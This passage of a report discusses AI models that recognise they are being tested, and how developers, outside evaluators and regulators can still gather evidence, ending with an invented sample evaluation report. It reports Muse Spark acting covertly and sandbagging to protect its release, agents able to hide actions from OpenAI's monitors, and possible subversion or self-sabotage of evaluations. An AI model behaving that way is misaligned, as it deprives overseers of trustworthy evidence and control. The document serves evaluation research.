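Apollo later saw even more remarks about testing from Meta's Muse Spark, which named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning. High awareness of being tested had made a good result from Opus 4.6 nearly worthless as evidence. The tests still produced evidence about Muse Spark despite its awareness, because the model acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to protect its release.

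According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model remarked on being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The figure applies only to that evaluation and is best treated as a minimum, especially since Anthropic had accidentally trained the model against its chain of thought.

When OpenAI announced in 2025 that training had reduced covert actions by o3 and o4-mini roughly thirtyfold, it warned that the results "may be confounded by increased situational awareness". Vishwarupe and colleagues build that caveat into a narrower claim, which the evidence supports, that the training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions. They say the developer can't claim a lasting reduction in real use until it has replayed the tasks in realistic conditions.

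In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its new safety processes give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". Outsiders can't check this, because it comes with no rate, limit or test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that would help. Testers would state which real settings a test represents poorly, and how far format effects, shortcuts and other unintended factors may have influenced the scores. Test recognition fits under both headings, so a developer could report it in this format.

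### Evidence that depends less on one test

Letting a few people use a model for real work largely avoids the problem of the model recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs, then restored limited access.

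The drawback of staged access is that the first failures affect real work. A small group also misses rare failures. If employees run 10,000 sessions, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Employees may also use a model for different work than customers do, and they may notice problems sooner.

Monitoring after release covers far more sessions, but it finds a problem only once the problem has reached users, and it can miss failures. If a monitor that catches every serious failure finds none in 100,000 sessions, the failure rate is probably below 0.003%, by the rule of three. If the monitor catches only half of such failures, the limit doubles to 0.006%, and if it catches none, the result sets no limit. Nobody can directly measure the catch rate for a failure that has never been seen. O'Brien cites a report by the US standards agency NIST that found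 broad agreement on the need for monitoring, but few validated methods and little common terminology.

Developers can also audit their existing records. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs and found the rise in probing. An audit like this doesn't depend on a single scenario, and the model can't change its past behaviour. But OpenAI knew what to look for only because of the attack, and it decides which findings to publish. Models may also help with the audit. O'Brien notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the systems used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own test.

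Outside evaluators can challenge a developer's account, but the developer mostly sets the limits of their review. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

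The terms of the programme that began in November are better. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

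### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Safety cases are useful for AI because they make developers write down how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion. A reader can then see what support would remain if one test turned out to be worthless.

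OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

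The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, and that developers store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover training, but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

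A threshold for test recognition could backfire if it counts only the model's remarks about being tested, because a developer could meet it by training the model not to make those remarks. Developers should therefore base the threshold on several measures, including some that don't rely on what the model writes, and should not train against any of them.

thezvi describes other parts of the guidelines. Staff write down in advance how a run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve it. He thinks that following the whole list would be a great improvement, but that it would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a developer working through a list of known risks will miss the others. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That change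 would help with recognition, since a model that starts to misbehave and then stops because it suspects a test leaves a warning that its final score does not show.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. Apollo's assessment is meant to complement them by examining four claims about subversion, which means covertly working against the developer:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
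- strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Test recognition mainly weakens the claim about evaluations. The claim about internal use can make up for some of this, because employees give the models real work. But it depends on the claim about detection, since OpenAI can know that models have not attempted subversion only if its monitors would have detected an attempt. If models can plan subversion without writing it down, the claims about internal use and detection both fail. The argument would then depend mostly on the claim about training incentives, and it is hard to prove that a large training run contained no incentive for subversion.

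### What policymakers could require

The ICML paper gives policy a role in encouraging and enabling developers to reduce the effects of recognition. O’Brien, whose analysis comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has three more specific proposals for the United States:

- Policymakers should set minimum standards for keeping models' reasoning readable, and a way to verify that developers meet them.
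- The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should work with developers on standards for outside access, including access to activations, information about training data, deployment settings and internal results.
- The same centre should develop guidance on safeguards and monitoring after release.

Access to activations would let outsiders try steering and probes, though neither method is reliable enough to be conclusive alone. Readable reasoning is probably the most urgent of the three, because much of the existing evidence on sandbagging comes from reading it, and a developer that switches to a less readable design may find it hard to switch back.

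The UK AI Security Institute already measures whether models recognise that they are being tested in its alignment evaluations. Souly and colleagues explain that models acting on this recognition "could invalidate the relationship between evaluation and deployment". This is a government evaluator's research practice and doesn't oblige developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under California's frontier AI act and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. In either case, the assessment can miss a risk if the model recognises that it is being tested. But a developer could complete the assessment without publishing how often its model recognised the tests, so a regulator who wants that figure should ask for it.

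Shared standards may come from the industry first. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis from 1 December, describes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability levels. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass, so we cannot yet tell whether hidden recognition of tests would count against a model.

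### A one-page report

The invented example below follows Vishwarupe and colleagues' list of items for a minimal report. The last item is the narrower claim that the evidence supports. The system in the example is an office assistant that can read a company's files and send email.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When it has the opportunity, the assistant emails confidential files to outsiders without permission in fewer than 1% of sessions. The tester fixed the limit and a 95% confidence level before the first run. |
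| Configuration | One named model version, with the production harness, prompt, filters and permissions. Another model simulates the email system. |
| Result | 4 leaks in 2,000 runs (0.2%). Each run replays a different real session and adds one opportunity to leak a file. |
| Recognition | 5% of runs by the assistant's own remarks, 40% when asked afterwards. When asked about matched real sessions, it calls 2% of them tests. |
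| Effect of recognition | Unsettled. The assistant leaks 0.25 percentage points more often when it believes the use is real, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.1. |
| Known faults | The scorer caught 19 of 20 leaks that the tester planted. An outage interrupted 12 runs, which the tester repeated. |
| Not covered | Other prompts and harnesses, emails written by attackers, and tasks longer than an hour. |
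| Permitted conclusion | In this configuration and on similar work, the leak rate is below about 0.8%, provided that the assistant recognised at most 40% of the runs. |

The estimated effect of recognition comes from a separate experiment that ran two versions of the test 1,000 times each. With an obvious cue, the assistant recognised 80% of the runs as tests and leaked once. Without the cue, it recognised 40% and leaked twice. Three leaks are too few to show whether recognition affects leaking, so the tester doesn't use this estimate to correct the result.

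The conclusion instead assumes the worst case, in which the assistant recognised 40% of the 2,000 runs as tests and never leaked in those. All four leaks then came from the other 1,200 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.76% on the leak rate. The scorer seems to miss one leak in 20, which raises the limit to 0.80%. If the assistant is instead more careless when it suspects a test, the result overstates the leak rate in real use, because the assistant suspects tests less often there.

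The weakest entry is the check on the scorer. Catching 19 of 20 planted leaks is consistent with a true catch rate of only 78%. At that rate, the upper limit would be 0.97%, and the claim would fail if the assistant had recognised more than about 42% of the runs as tests. A regulator could reasonably ask the tester to plant 100 leaks before accepting the claim. If the scorer caught 95 of them, even a cautious estimate of its catch rate would lower the limit to about 0.85%. Planting those leaks would take much less work than another 2,000 runs.
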